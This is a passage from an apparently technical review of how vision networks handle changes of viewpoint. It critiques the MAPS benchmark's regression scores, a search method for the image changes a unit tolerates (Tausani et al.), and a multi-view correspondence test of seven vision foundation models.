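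In MAPS, distance varies from 1 to 8 units, so in half of the pictures the object appears less than about a quarter as wide as it does at the minimum distance. Elevation varies over 180°, apparently from directly above the object to directly below it. If so, a third of the pictures are taken from within 30° of one of these extremes, compared with 13% if the camera positions were spread evenly over a sphere. These choices probably make distance and elevation look more important than they would be in ordinary photographs.

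Rescaling the margin also means that the coefficients rank the factors within a model but don't measure how robust the model is. For example, one model's margin might fall from 11 to 9 as the camera moves away, and another's from 5 to −5. If both fall linearly and nothing else affects them, both models get a coefficient of −1, although the first is always right and the second is wrong half the time. The viewpoint shares of Aubry and Russell have a similar weakness.

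### From the answer to the units

A stable margin doesn't require invariant units, as with the view-tuned chair units described earlier. MAPS could help test the units directly, because the same regression works with a unit's activation in place of the margin. Galella and colleagues point out this use but report regressions only for the margin. A score for units would also need a test of selectivity.

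They do show the activations of one intermediate layer per model for a single strawberry. They varied azimuth and background hue through a full circle each, then compressed each layer's activations to three dimensions. Two independent circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and this shape appeared in several of the models. A layer completely invariant to azimuth would produce only the circle for hue, so the activations of these layers still depend on the viewing direction, even though a strawberry looks much the same from every side. But the compression method mainly preserves which points are neighbours rather than the distances between them, so the size of the ring for azimuth doesn't show how strongly the layer responds to it.

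### Searching for the changes a unit tolerates

All the tests of units described so far begin with a transformation that the experimenter has chosen. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead search for the changes that a unit tolerates. They start from a reference picture *x*\* that strongly activates the unit, and look for a picture *x* that does two things at once:

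- it makes ‖*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*\*)‖ as large as possible, where *a* is the list of activations in an earlier layer or the pixels themselves;
- it keeps |*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x*\*)| as small as possible, where *u* is the activation of the unit.

A generator network turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. In each round, the method tries 50 lists and ranks the resulting pictures. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The top 30% guide the next round, and the search runs for up to 500 rounds. It needs only the tested network's activations, not its weights, so researchers could also use it with neurons in an animal.

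Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of ResNet-50, each of which stands for one class. In a version of the network trained to resist small adversarial changes, the search found pictures that differed from the reference more than two typical ImageNet photographs differ from each other. These pictures activated the unit 34% less on average than the reference, a synthetic image designed to activate it as strongly as possible, but most still activated it more than 99.9% of natural photographs do. Strong rotations, shifts and changes of size altered the pixels less but reduced the activation much more.

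When the search tried to alter the pixels, it mostly changed brightness and contrast. When it tried to alter a middle layer, it changed texture and colour, and with a late layer, it tended to change the viewpoint or add more copies of the object. If the description of the late-layer changes is right, the late layer still responds to viewpoint while the output unit responds little to it. This fits Bakry and colleagues' finding that viewpoint information remains until just before the output.

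However, the evidence that the three sets of pictures differ in viewpoint comes only from looking at them. A classifier could tell the sets apart, which shows that they differ but not that they differ in pose. The generator has no 3D model, so nobody can say how many degrees an object has turned. Searching over the settings of a renderer such as the one in MAPS would give the tolerated range in degrees, but would limit the search to changes the renderer offers.

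In a test with 25 people, pictures from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognize when the search altered later layers. For the standard network, pictures from the late layer were the easiest to recognize. Units therefore tolerate some changes that people don't, which a test with ordinary rotations would not reveal.

Tausani and colleagues also tried the method on 50 units in each of two hidden layers, altering only the pixels. The layer sizes they report suggest that each unit was a single position in a channel. The resulting pictures kept the feature the unit responds to, but much of the rest changed. Part of the apparent tolerance to these changes may come from areas of the picture that don't affect the unit.

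### Features of foundation models across views

Foundation models are large pretrained networks used as a starting point for many tasks. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of seven such models, all vision transformers, stay consistent as the camera moves. They used video frames of real objects from 15 categories, sorted by angle from 0° to 90° in steps of 15°.

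They stored the features of each patch from some of the views, along with a label such as "sofa" or "background". For every patch in a new view, they found the 30 stored patches with the most similar features and combined their labels. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. In the easiest condition, the stored views were at most 15° from the new ones. In the hardest, the only stored view was at 0°.

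| Model | Easiest | Hardest | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

With one stored view, the scores fell most over the first few steps and then levelled off. Only TIPS lost more than 10% of its 0° score in a single step, between 15° and 30°.

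The three DINO models learned without labels, partly by giving similar features to altered copies of the same picture. Lilova and colleagues suggest that this training makes the models' features more stable across views. But the seven models differ in their training images as well as their objectives, and CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, lost less than the original DINO.

DINOv3 and DINOv2 could have such small losses without encoding much about three-dimensional shape. A patch from the back of a sofa can match one from its front because both show the same fabric, and any part of a sofa counts as a correct match for any other part. The comparison also uses all of a patch's features together, so it doesn't show whether a few or most of them stay constant.
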